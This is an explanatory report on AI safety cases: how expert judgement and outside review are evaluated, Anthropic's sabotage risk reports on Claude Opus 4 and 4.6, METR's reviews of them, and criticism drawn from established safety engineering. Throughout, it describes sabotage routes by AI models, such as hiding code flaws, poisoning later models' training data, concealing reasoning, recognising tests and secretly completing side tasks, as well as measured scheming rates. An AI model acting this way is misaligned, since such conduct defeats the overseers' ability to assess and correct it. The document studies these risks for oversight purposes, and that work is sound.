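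Expert opinion also needs evidence that it is reliable. A safety case should report what the experts saw, whether they formed their views separately, where they disagreed and how accurate their earlier judgements were. In the biology trial with novices, for instance, the forecasters expected about twice as many people to succeed without a language model as actually did.

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, criticises current practice for confirmation bias, for writing the safety case after the engineering is finished, and for treating it as paperwork. In his method, engineers look for ways the system may be unsafe. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest writing a counter-case to try to refute the claim. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical of a related idea, the "risk case", which they say its inventors meant to replace the safety case. They report that authorities such as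 the UK Ministry of Defence have rejected it. A counter-case can still be a good way to find doubts, even if nobody submits it to a regulator.

Outside reviewers have less reason to favour the developer's conclusion. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties check whether a case is complete and its evidence authentic. They also propose a registry of approved versions so that oversight bodies can trace changes. The reviewers' check has little value if they cannot see the evidence.

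### Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage

In October 2025, Anthropic published a document that resembles a safety case for its deployed models, together with an outside review. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assess whether these models might, on their own, take harmful actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They conclude that the risk is very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for obligations it may later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers severe risks from its models.

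METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) sets out Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic considered nine routes to harm, such as hiding flaws in code or corrupting the training data of later models. It also made three general claims about Opus 4: that it is unreliable at long, complex tasks, that it cannot reliably hide its reasoning when it attempts them, and that it is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

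The primary evidence consisted of capability tests, an assessment of the model's behaviour in invented scenarios, and observations of its behaviour in use. The secondary evidence included trials in which auditors searched for planted flaws, and a review by an internal team whose job is to challenge such conclusions. Anthropic also gave METR evidence about the accuracy of its monitors.

METR read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review and sample data from the behaviour assessment. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, as it had done with OpenAI for GPT-5. One of these was that developers had not penalised the model for reasoning about deception or other misbehaviour. Listing the assumptions made them explicit, so a reviewer can question them.

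Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This matters because Anthropic relied on the written reasoning as evidence, and such pressure makes it less trustworthy.

METR wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but it had completed only one interview when it published. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistency. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation went into the new model than into earlier ones. It relied on Anthropic's word for much of this material.

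METR agreed that the risk was very low, but disputed some of the support for that conclusion. It thought the model might hide bad goals, or recognise a test, without writing anything about it. It gave little weight to the trials with planted flaws because the flaws were broad and easy to trigger, so the trials showed little about whether auditors would catch subtle ones. METR also considered testing Anthropic's monitors on its own MALT transcripts, but decided against it because the behaviours in MALT did not closely match those the monitors were meant to detect.

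An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new, so at least 11 of the original issues disappeared as the review and the document it assessed were revised. Readers can see how many issues METR first raised, but not what most of them were. Anthropic had the right to check the review for confidential information and asked for no changes.

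### The report on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic wrote another sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the version of 11 February, and a second METR review with the same title covers a revision that METR received on 3 March. Anthropic does not divide its four general claims into primary and secondary, but they fit those roles fairly well:

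| Anthropic's claim | Role | METR in February | METR in March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its training methods are unlikely to produce a model with coherent dangerous goals | Primary | Mostly agree | Agree |
| Its assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Primary | Agree | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Secondary | Uncertain | Uncertain |
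| Limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards | Primary | Agree | Agree |

METR therefore accepted that the assessment had found nothing, but was not convinced that it would have found dangerous goals if they existed. METR expected the model to recognise artificial scenarios, and knew of milder misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested that there might be more that it had missed. Without secondary evidence on these points, the clean assessment supports a much weaker conclusion than it appears to.

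METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do on its own. The main evidence was a small survey of employees. If a new ability were visible to one employee in ten, a survey of 15 people would have a 21% chance of including nobody who had seen it. METR also wanted falsifiable predictions about long tasks, and stronger attempts to make the model hide its reasoning, for example through fine-tuning.

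The behaviour assessment also lacked an acceptance criterion. According to METR, Anthropic never said, even roughly, how much or what kind of misaligned behaviour would count as a sign of dangerous goals. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell what result would have counted against the claim.

Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing suspicious side tasks in a test called SHADE-Arena. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about this ability and slightly more worried about uncaught errors in the other experiments. This was reasonable, since the same organisation had produced and checked all the experiments.

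In another case, a fairly small piece of secondary evidence was enough to substantially reduce METR's uncertainty. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that rewarded power-seeking, but the scan had failed on 4% of tasks. A basic human review found that the unscanned tasks did not seem more worrying than the rest.

METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report, and judged that publishing them would not have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk. METR also received private answers to more than two dozen questions. These may matter more to outside readers, because they changed METR's view of several issues and METR did not assess which answers belonged in the report.

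### Agreement with the conclusion

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. In its summary of the two reviews, METR (2026) adds that it was confident partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

This field evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model, so it could not have supported the decision to release it. It is also weak evidence about some of the routes to harm, because a model that quietly weakened safety research or hid flaws in code would cause no visible incident for some time.

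METR accepted the conclusion although it was uncertain about one of the four general claims. The conclusion can still hold if the other claims and the safeguards are sufficient without that claim, but a safety case should show this explicitly. In 2025, METR had asked Anthropic to identify the critical evidence, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong. With an answer, readers would have known how much the uncertainty about hidden goals matters.

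METR published its reviews of both versions and recommends reading the first, because it reflects the report as METR originally received it. METR (2026) followed the same practice in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models pose very little catastrophic risk through automated research and development. Publishing the original objections improves on the 2025 review, because readers can see what the outside check caught.

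### Criticism from established safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues argue that most frontier AI safety cases borrow the name from established industries but leave out much of the method. Their main complaint is that developers tend to wait until a model is built, test it shortly before release, and argue from the results that it is safe to deploy. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence.

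They also find gaps in the analysis of hazards. Some authors count only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, which leaves it unclear how to treat the same fault when it does less harm. Feakins and colleagues also object to the layout of the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, because one of its claims rests directly on evidence, without the argument where a reviewer would look for reasons to trust a test.

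Their alternative begins with a list of hazardous events. For each event, the developer gives evidence from development, deployment and the period after release. Their two examples are a model deceiving its developers and a model helping people make weapons of mass destruction.

The proposal would give reviewers more to examine, but they would still need secondary evidence. As an example of risk reduction, Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut a model's rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The same work also found evaluation awareness, which may account for part of the drop, so the full reduction may not carry over to real use. A developer who put the 1% figure into a safety case would have to address this possibility before anyone could accept the remaining scheming as residual risk.

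The comparison with aircraft is also limited because aircraft engineers usually know how a design decision affects the chance of failure, while developers of language models often discover what a model can do only after training it. For this reason, Lee and colleagues argue that traditional methods are insufficient on their own. They add that a company may build its product on another firm's model, which can change without notice after the safety case is complete.

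The criticism also applies less to Anthropic's sabotage reports than to cases that rely only on tests before release, because one of the four claims about Opus 4.6 concerns how Anthropic trains its models. But the pilot report shows that Anthropic discovered the pressure on the model's written reasoning only when METR asked about it, after the model was in use. Anthropic would have found the problem earlier if it had recorded that pressure during training and checked the record then.
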